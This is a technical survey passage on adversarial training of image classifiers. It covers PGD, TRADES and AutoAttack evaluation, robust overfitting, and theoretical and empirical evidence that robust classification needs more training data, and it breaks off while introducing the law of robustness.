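# The limits of adversarial training against norm-bounded attacks, and the role of unlabeled data

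## How adversarial training works and how robustness is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower a *loss*, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. In 2013 researchers reported that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image make these networks misclassify it, even when a person sees no difference from the original. An image altered in this way is an *adversarial example*.

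Adversarial training, the most successful empirical defence, trains a network on adversarial examples that are recomputed against the current network at each step. On CIFAR-10, a small and easy dataset, the best ordinary networks classify over 99% of test images correctly, while the best adversarially trained network classifies about 74% correctly under attack. Some of this gap comes from a shortage of training examples, and unlabeled images, which are easy to collect or generate, can reduce that shortage.

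### Norm balls and datasets

CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-100 has the same format with 100 classes. MNIST, an easier set, contains handwritten digits, and ImageNet has over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so most of the research uses CIFAR-10.

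Researchers define a small change by choosing a norm, which measures the size of the perturbation $\delta$ added to the image, and a bound $\epsilon$. The set of all inputs within $\epsilon$ of an image is its *norm ball*. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the standard CIFAR-10 bound is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker may move every value up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, with a standard bound of 128/255, or roughly 0.5. Under this bound, an attacker could shift one value by 128 levels or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 levels each.

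*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers chose these bounds so that the true class should stay the same anywhere in the ball. It calls robustness inside the ball necessary but not sufficient, because a rotated or recoloured image can lie far outside the ball and still show the same object.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each image's loss with the worst loss in its norm ball:

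$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct class. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the perturbed images that the attack finds. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation in the ball can fool the network on that image.

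Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation. The simplest one computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes several smaller steps instead:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

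The attack begins at a random point in the ball. At each step it computes the gradient at the current point and moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. If a value leaves the ball, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the nearest permitted value. For example, with $\epsilon$ at 8 levels and $\alpha$ at 2, a colour value of 100 can rise to at most 108. If the random start is 103 and the gradient is positive three times in a row, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108.

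Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven such steps. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images, it reached many distinct maxima, but their loss values were closely concentrated, with no extreme outliers. This gave them some reason to trust such a crude search. Networks trained with the single full-size step at this bound overfitted to its narrow set of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD.

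Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. A ten-step attack therefore adds ten gradient computations to the one that updates the parameters, and training takes roughly eleven times as long as standard training. This is why researchers have put much work into attacks that need less computation.

These experiments used a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. The network had ten times the usual number of filters per layer. Most later studies use networks from this family, called WideResNets, and name them by depth and width, so WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and ten times the usual width. Mądry and colleagues' wide network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

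### A linear example

A linear classifier shows why small changes can do so much damage. Let it score an input as $w \cdot x + b$ and choose between the classes $y=+1$ and $y=-1$ by the sign of the score. The *margin* $m = y(w\cdot x + b)$ is positive when the answer is correct. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $y\,w\cdot\delta$. If no entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\epsilon$, the attacker does best by moving each entry the full distance against its weight, $\delta = -\epsilon\, y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which gives

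$$m_{\text{worst}} = m - \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = m - \epsilon\|w\|_1$$

Suppose $w = (3, -2, 1)$, $\epsilon = 0.1$, and an input of class $+1$ has a margin of 0.5. The worst perturbation is $(-0.1, +0.1, -0.1)$. It lowers the margin by $0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6$, to $-0.1$, so the classifier now assigns the input to class $-1$.

The combined effect of small changes to the inputs grows with the number of inputs. If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 can lower its margin by 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move the margin by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less, so a classifier can tolerate noise well and still fail under attack.

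For a linear model, the single-step attack is exact because the gradient points the same way everywhere. Adversarial training then amounts to ordinary training with $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ subtracted from every margin, which penalizes reliance on many weak features at once. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction inside the ball, so the attack needs several steps.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of images the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within $\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, so that some permitted perturbation flips the answer. Their training loss, TRADES, has one term for each:

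$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities the network assigns to $x$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how much the probabilities at the perturbed image $x'$ differ from those at $x$. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as $1/\lambda$, but other works, including *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), use $\beta$. PGD also finds $x'$ here, starting from $x$ plus a little random noise because the divergence has zero gradient at $x$.

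The parameter $\beta$ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With a small residual network on CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only six points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by more than five. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the second term of the loss contains no label, so unlabeled images can contribute to it.

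### Upper bounds, lower bounds and gradient masking

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. *Robust accuracy* is the share it gets right under every perturbation in the ball, but computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In practice, an evaluator runs an attack and counts the images that are still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might cause more errors. *Certified accuracy* gives a lower bound, because it counts only images proven to be classified correctly under every perturbation in the ball.

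The two bounds can be close. For one small network from 2020 on the RobustBench leaderboard, the provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and the accuracy under attack is 32.64%, though its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. For networks trained without certification in mind, the provable bounds are often far below the true robust accuracy, so researchers rank models by their accuracy under attack.

A weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. In *gradient masking*, a defence leaves the network as vulnerable as before but makes its gradients useless to the attacker. Croce and Hein (2020) give a simple example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. A network computes raw scores, or logits, and converts them to probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant changes no decision, but it pushes the probability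 of the chosen class so close to 1 that the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. One published network classified 79.67% of test images correctly under a cross-entropy attack but only 40.22% under a mixed set of attacks. Another network's accuracy fell from 89.48% to zero.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that evaluators would have no settings to get wrong. It comprises four attacks:

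- APGD with the cross-entropy loss. APGD is a version of PGD that begins with a step of $2\epsilon$, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far.
- APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes. This loss divides the gap between the correct logit and its rival by another gap between logits, so that rescaling cancels out.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer.
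- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores and therefore works even where gradients are worthless.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein retested 49 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 models and thirty points for eight. Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

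RobustBench publishes a ranking of submitted models based on this test, which Croce and colleagues run themselves. They exclude three kinds of classifier that tend to hinder attacks without being more robust: those with zero gradients, those that make random choices, and those that run an optimisation loop for each prediction. A separate column gives the lowest accuracy to which any known attack has reduced each model.

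That column shows where AutoAttack overestimates robustness. MeanSparse, an operator added to an already trained network, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10, which would be the record, but an attack adapted to the operator lowered the score to 73.10%. A model with a differential-equation block dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators used adversarial examples computed on the plain network underneath it. The corrections are tiny for plain adversarially trained networks. On the CIFAR-100 list, the newer attack MALT lowered the robust accuracy of RobustBench's top model by 0.01 points and that of a smaller model by 0.06.

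A broader test in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gave a similar result. The paper compared AutoAttack with larger ensembles of gradient-based attacks, which used up to 12,000 passes through the network per image, on 1,000 images per model. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the new ensembles did slightly worse than AutoAttack on the 13 models held back for testing, by 0.2 points on average. Under $\ell_2$, they brought robust accuracy 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack did, but most of that difference came from models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. For the four CIFAR-10 models that the paper lists as trained for $\ell_2$, the difference was 0.1 points or less.

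More computation on the same kind of attack therefore does not break the networks that withstand AutoAttack. Every attack in the new ensembles uses gradients, so the comparison cannot rule out gradient masking. The evidence on masking comes instead from Square Attack, which does not use gradients, and from attacks tailored to particular defences. Researchers still compare AutoAttack's components to check for masking. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a study of fast training methods, FAB and Square Attack found nothing that APGD had missed, which is consistent with the absence of masking. An AutoAttack figure at 8/255 is probably right to within a few tenths of a point for an ordinary adversarially trained network, but it may be several points too high for a network with unusual components.

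The figure also applies to only one value of $\epsilon$. Scionis and colleagues found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the $\ell_2$ ranking as $\epsilon$ varied.

### The gap in numbers

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) noted a puzzling gap on CIFAR-10 between clean accuracy, which is about 100%, and $\ell_\infty$ robustness, which barely exceeds 70%. The best ordinary model in *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, reaches 99.44% clean accuracy. An ordinary WRN-28-10 on the RobustBench list scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack.

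The table lists the best entry from each year in which the record rose, based on the leaderboard as of April 2026. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy known for each model under perturbations of up to 8/255. The last column gives the share of unperturbed images that the model classifies correctly.

| Year | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lost to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
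| 2018 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10% |
| 2019 | real | 89.69% | 59.53% | 30.16% |
| 2020 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.23% |
| 2021 | real | 92.23% | 66.56% | 25.67% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.27% | 71.07% | 22.20% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97% |

Every record after the first used images from outside CIFAR-10. The largest jump, more than 15 points, came in 2019, and the next five years added about 14 more. Both parts of the error, as Zhang and colleagues divide it, have roughly halved since 2018, with natural error falling from 12.9% to 6.3% and boundary error from 43.1% to 20.0%. Boundary error is still about three times natural error, and by the reasoning behind the 8/255 bound, nearly all the perturbed images it counts should still show their original class.

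## Why robust classification needs more training examples

A network can classify nearly all of its training images correctly under attack and still misclassify many new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it classified the whole training set correctly under PGD attack. Its accuracy on attacked test images was only about 47%, roughly 50 points lower. On clean test images it was about 87%, so most of the generalisation gap appeared only under attack. On MNIST, the same kind of training gave around 90% accuracy on attacked test images, close to the accuracy on attacked training images.

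The CIFAR-10 result suggests that 50,000 images are enough to learn ordinary classification but too few for robust classification. If the problem had been that the network was too small to resist attacks, it should have performed poorly on the training images too.

### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Some of the gap opens late in training. In ordinary deep learning, people usually train for as long as they can, because test performance tends to keep improving even after the network fits every training image. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this hurts in adversarial training. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked the robust error under a PGD attack. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, after 100 epochs (passes through the data) and again after 150. The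 robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training error kept falling. They called this *robust overfitting*.

They found it on four datasets, including SVHN, a large set of photographed house numbers. The $\ell_\infty$ bound was 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the other three.

| Dataset | Norm | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Increase |
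|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$ | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$ | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$ | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$ | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$ | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$ | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 |

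The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the parameters from the epoch with the lowest robust error. Choosing that epoch on the test set would leak information, so Rice and colleagues also chose it using 1,000 held-out training images. A ResNet-18, a smaller residual network, had a robust test error of 46.9% at the epoch chosen this way, compared with 46.7% at its best epoch on the test set.

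Early stopping also changed how newer training methods compared with the original, PGD training. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement. When Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code to completion, the error rose from 44.1% at the best epoch to 50.6% at the end. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% on the same architecture against the same 20-step attack. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the recent gains from new algorithms.

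They then tuned and tested other standard remedies for overfitting on the ResNet-18. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ penalties discourage large parameters, cutout hides a random patch of each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The last remedy adds 500,000 images with *pseudo-labels*, labels that an ordinary trained classifier assigned.

| Method | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
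|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| Extra pseudo-labeled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

Only the extra images clearly improved on early stopping, and only when combined with it. When the extra images were used without early stopping, the robust test error varied widely from epoch to epoch even after training had converged, and on average it was no better than the error with early stopping alone.

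Changing the learning-rate schedule or the network's size did not remove robust overfitting either. With smoother schedules, robust test error changed more smoothly but still eventually rose, and it was higher at the best epoch. Wider networks had lower robust test error, but the gap between the best and final epochs remained at every width.

Early stopping recovers about 8 points on CIFAR-10, a small part of the 50-point accuracy gap between training and test images. The improvement from extra images suggests that a shortage of data causes much of the rest.

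### The Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues showed mathematically that robust classification can need far more examples than ordinary classification. Their main model has two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*, \sigma^2 I)$$

The vector $\theta^*$ is the mean of class $+1$, and $-\theta^*$ is the mean of class $-1$. Every entry of $x$ also has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The length of $\theta^*$ is $\sqrt d$, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The learner does not know $\theta^*$ and has to estimate it from $n$ labeled examples. A natural method is to flip the sign of the examples from class $-1$ and average them all:

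$$\hat w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i$$

The classifier then labels a new input by the sign of $\hat w\cdot x$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that a single example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability, if $\sigma$ is no larger than a constant times $d^{1/4}$. They also proved that averaging on the order of $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples is enough for robustness to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of size $\epsilon$, when $\epsilon$ is between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$. For smaller perturbations, one example is still enough.

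The error of a linear classifier in this model has an exact formula. For fixed weights $w$, the margin $y\,w\cdot x$ follows a normal distribution with mean $w\cdot\theta^*$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|_2$. The worst perturbation lowers every margin by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, as in the linear example above. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, then

$$\text{clean error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{w\cdot\theta^*}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right), \qquad \text{robust error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{w\cdot\theta^* - \epsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

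Take $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.25$ and a $\theta^*$ whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$. With one example, each weight is the correct value of $\pm1$ plus noise with standard deviation 10, so the weight has the correct sign only 54% of the time. Even so, these weak hints add up:

- The mean margin $w\cdot\theta^*$ is about 10,000, because the correct parts of the weights contribute 1 each and the noise mostly cancels.
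- The length $\|w\|_2$ is about $\sqrt{10{,}000\times(1+100)} \approx 1{,}005$, so the standard deviation of the margin is about 10,050.
- The clean error is therefore $\Phi(-10{,}000/10{,}050) \approx 16\%$.

The noise helps the attacker because it never cancels in $\|w\|_1$. The weights have an average size of about 8, so the attack lowers every margin by about $0.25\times 80{,}200 \approx 20{,}050$. The mean margin falls to about $-10{,}050$, and the robust error is about 84%.

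Averaging more examples divides the noise in each weight by $\sqrt n$:

| Examples | Average weight size | Standard deviation of margin | Reduction by attack | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 10,050 | 20,050 | 16% | 84% |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3,320 | 6,620 | 0.1% | 15% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1,410 | 2,920 | near zero | near zero |

When trained on ten examples, the classifier is almost perfect on clean inputs but still fails on about one in seven attacked inputs. Each weight is mostly noise, which does little harm on clean inputs because about half of the noise raises the margin and the rest lowers it. An attack changes the input so that thousands of these noisy weights all lower the margin.

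The noise here is slightly too large for one training example to give 1% clean error. At $\sigma = 6.5$, the same formula gives a clean error of about 1% and a robust error of about 77% from one training example.

The formula also shows where $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ comes from. For each entry, the attack lowers the margin by $\epsilon$ times the average weight size, while the correct part of the weight contributes 1. When noise dominates, the average weight size is about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. So $0.8\,\epsilon\sigma/\sqrt n$ must be less than 1, which means $n$ must exceed about $0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ grows as $d^{1/4}$, which is about the most noise that still allows learning from a single example, then this threshold grows as $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$.

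### The lower bound for every learning algorithm

Averaging might simply be a poor way to learn a robust classifier. Schmidt and colleagues ruled this out by proving a lower bound for every possible learning algorithm, including those that produce nonlinear classifiers. They let $\sigma$ be a constant times $d^{1/4}$ and drew the entries of $\theta^*$ at random from a standard normal distribution. The expected robust error is then at least $\tfrac12(1-1/d)$ whenever

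$$n \le c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

for some constant $c$. A classifier that gives the same answer for every input also has a robust error of one half, so below this number of examples learning achieves almost nothing. The lower bound matches the upper bound except for constants and the factor $\log d$.

The proof considers what the examples reveal about $\theta^*$. After $n$ examples, the best estimate of $\theta^*$ is the average $\hat w$ shrunk towards zero:

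$$m = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\hat w$$

Suppose no entry of $m$ is larger than $\epsilon$ in absolute value. The attacker can then subtract $m$ from every input of class $+1$ and add it to every input of class $-1$. Given the training examples, the two classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so no classifier can tell them apart. These two perturbations work against every algorithm trained on those examples.

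With few examples, the entries of $m$ are small. For one example and $\sigma=10$, their typical size is about 0.1. The factor $\log d$ appears because the proof requires even the largest of the $d$ entries to stay below $\epsilon$.

This requirement makes the bound weak at realistic sizes. With $d = 10{,}000$, $\sigma=10$ and $\epsilon=0.25$, the constants in the proof give a threshold of about 0.08 examples. The theorem therefore does not rule out learning from one example, although averaging fails badly in that setting. If $\sigma = d^{1/4}$, the threshold reaches one example only at about four million dimensions. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) pointed out that the bound essentially ignores the random noise in the inputs, which also causes errors. That paper identified an optimal learning rule for the model and used it to describe more precisely how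 many examples are needed. Later work by Dan and colleagues gave tight upper and lower bounds for two Gaussian classes under any norm, according to *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020).

The theorems therefore describe how the number of training examples needed for robust classification grows with dimension, but they don't give a usable estimate of that number for CIFAR-10. In the same Gaussian model, most of the additional examples can be unlabeled.

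### Binary data and thresholding

The gap depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues showed this with a second model, which they called the Bernoulli model, where every entry of an input is either $+1$ or $-1$. Each class has an ideal pattern, $\theta^*$ for class $+1$ and $-\theta^*$ for class $-1$, and each entry matches its class pattern with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$.

For example, let $d=10{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.1$, so that 60% of the entries match on average. If a linear classifier uses a single example as its weights, its margin on a new input has a mean of about 400 and a standard deviation of about 100, so the clean error is well below 0.1%. But all the weights have size 1, so changing each entry by $\epsilon$ can lower the margin by $10{,}000\,\epsilon$. An $\epsilon$ of 0.04 is enough to cancel the mean margin.

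More examples can make a linear classifier robust only to small enough perturbations. Schmidt and colleagues proved that when $\tau$ is of order $d^{-1/4}$, the number of examples any linear classifier needs to resist perturbations of order $\tau$ grows roughly as $\sqrt d$. For perturbations larger than $3\tau$, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, however many examples it learns from.

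A nonlinear thresholding step removes the need for extra examples. Before classifying, it replaces every nonnegative entry with $+1$ and every negative entry with $-1$. If an attacker with $\epsilon = 0.9$ lowers an entry from $+1$ to $0.1$, thresholding restores it to $+1$. For any $\epsilon$ below 1, this step undoes the entire attack, so one example is enough for robust classification as well.

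MNIST resembles this model because most of its pixels are almost fully black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholding filters, the network needed significantly fewer images to become robust. Even without adversarial training, thresholding gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness to perturbations of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, which explains why early success on MNIST was a poor guide to harder datasets.

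### From the models to photographs

The Gaussian result does not prove that classifying photographs robustly needs more data. The lower bound applies to an algorithm that has to work for most possible values of $\theta^*$. Schmidt and colleagues noted that an algorithm could do better on real images if it had prior information about them, some of which is already built into convolutional networks. The noise in real images could also be much smaller than the Gaussian model assumes. The model also assumes that the noise in every entry is independent, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph are closely related. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that bounds on robust generalization unavoidably depend on dimension unless the data have additional structure.

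To measure the effect of training set size on image classification, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on random, class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset size and attack strength, they kept the best result over several network sizes and training perturbations, so that the comparison would depend less on any one choice of settings. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more training images than reaching it on clean images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. CIFAR-10 was too small to show this pattern, so they could not determine how many images would be enough.

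Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured the effect of dataset size in a different setting. They used *1-Lipschitz* networks, in which two outputs are never further apart than their inputs. If the correct class's score leads the others by enough, no perturbation within the bound can change the prediction, so the reported accuracies are certified. They allowed $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 36/255, much smaller than the usual 128/255.

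One study trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets so that every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Increasing computation alone helped much less, and the benefit faded. After long training, a fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one, which suggests that the prior knowledge built into convolution adds little to this kind of robustness.

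With the full training set, certified accuracy was about 62%, while an ordinary network's clean accuracy was 94%. If each doubling of the training set kept adding 5 points, closing this gap would take six or seven doublings, or about four million images. But the gains cannot stay that large until the gap closes, and the MNIST results already flatten near the top. The slope is also weak evidence about robustness to $\ell_\infty$ attacks at 8/255, because the norm, bound and training method all differ.

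Prach and Lampert checked whether the 1-Lipschitz networks were too limited. Without data augmentation, the networks could fit the CIFAR-10 training set almost perfectly with certified robustness, but their test results were far worse. They also built one architecture that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending only on the training loss. The architecture could therefore fit the training data robustly and generalise without robustness, but it could not generalise robustly with the available data. They cautioned that fitting 50,000 images does not show that a network is large enough for the full range of possible images, so larger networks may still help once there is more data.

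### Low-magnitude features

Prach and Lampert also gave a theoretical example in which the gap is much larger than $\sqrt d$. Each input has $d-1$ large entries of $\pm1$ and one tiny entry. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of the large entries, and the sign of the tiny entry always matches the label.

An ordinary classifier can read the label from the tiny entry and never make a mistake. An attacker can set that entry to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule instead. A perfect robust classifier exists, but because the rule is arbitrary, the labels of some combinations reveal nothing about the labels of others. With 23 entries, there are $2^{22}$, or about 4.2 million, combinations of the large ones. A training set of 50,000 examples covers at most 1.2% of them, and any learner can only guess the labels of the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, its robust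 accuracy is at most about 50.6%. The number of examples needed to cover most combinations grows exponentially with the dimension.

Real images have more regular labels than this, but they may share the problem if their tiny features are easier to learn from than their large ones. To test this, Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They kept only some of the 3,072 components, converted these back into images, and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on the resulting images.

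| Components kept | Share of variance | Clean test accuracy, ordinary network | Certified training accuracy | Certified test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network reached 85% accuracy on them. The 1-Lipschitz network did no better than guessing on the same components, even on its training images, because the differences between classes were too small to survive a perturbation. An ordinary network still reached 39% accuracy on the last 1,024 components, which contain 0.02% of the variance.

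Combining the large components 1–16 with the tiny components 513–3,072 comes closest to the theoretical example. An ordinary network classified 86% of test images correctly by using the tiny components. The 1-Lipschitz network had to rely on the large ones, and it classified training images much better than test images.

These results show that CIFAR-10 contains useful information that a robust classifier cannot use. This information may not account for the whole gap, because the first 512 components alone gave 91% clean accuracy but only 61% certified accuracy. Some of those 512 components also have low variance, so the experiment does not show exactly where the difficulty lies.

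### What networks memorise late in training

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what a network learns during robust overfitting. It ranks CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training, and follows the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the hardest training images and fall rapidly on the test set. Accuracy on the easiest images stayed the same. The effect grew with $\epsilon$. In ordinary training, test accuracy fell only slightly.

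Lee and colleagues' explanation is that hard images lie close to the decision boundary, so a perturbation raises their difficulty much more than it does for easy images. The network can then fit them only by memorising their labels. In support of this, removing hard images after the first 100 epochs increased robust test accuracy by more than it increased accuracy in ordinary training. Removal also risks losing useful images, so they propose keeping them all and training with less certain labels on the harder ones. The result qualifies the case for more data, since an unrepresentative image can do more harm than good.

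*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) looked at the test images that a network classified robustly at its best epoch but not at its last. At the last epoch, the network still classified them correctly without an attack, but its predictions had become much more sensitive to perturbations. The paper attributes this to memorised noise that an attacker can exploit. Similarly, in the Gaussian model, the classifier learns the correct signal, but an attacker can use the noise in its weights to override that signal.

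Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, proposed a different account based on features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, appear on both automobiles and trucks. They help rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but they also raise the score of the wrong vehicle. Once the training loss is low, the easiest way to lower it further is to rely less on wheels and more on features specific to one class. Wei and colleagues found that the features a ResNet-18 used for different classes grew more similar until the best epoch, the 108th of 200, and then less similar as robust test accuracy declined.

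This account also explains why *knowledge distillation* helps. The method trains a network partly on another network's class probabilities, which can give a truck some probability of being an automobile. Wei and colleagues found that distillation preserved the shared features and reduced robust overfitting. Their evidence shows that shared features and robustness are lost together, but not whether one loss causes the other.

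Memorising noise does not always reduce robustness. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches. In their model, one patch contains the class signal and the others contain noise. They proved that the network can fit its training set almost perfectly and still have a low robust test error if the perturbations are small relative to the signal and there are enough training examples. The required number of examples grows in inverse proportion to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so a weaker signal requires more examples.

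Other researchers attribute robust overfitting to the training objective. *PRBench* (2025) cites Xiao and colleagues' finding that taking the maximum over perturbations makes the loss less smooth and adds a term to the gap between training and test performance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats the min-max formulation as the cause. It replaces the shared loss with separate objectives for the attacker and the network, and the attacker directly optimizes the margin by which the network is right or wrong. This change eliminated robust overfitting in its experiments. A shortage of data therefore cannot be the only cause of the late decline, but the larger gap between robust accuracy on training and test images remains even without that decline.

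## Whether robustness requires larger models or costs accuracy

More training images would help little if the network were too small to learn from them, or if no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Theorists have argued that both limits exist.

### The law of robustness

The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the steepest rate at which its output changes as its input moves, measured here in Euclidean distance. A classifier with a small constant and clear margins between its class scores resists small perturbations. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly, with a small constant, takes far more parameters than fitting it at all. If a model $f$ with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy training points in $d$ dimensions, then up to constants and logarithmic factors

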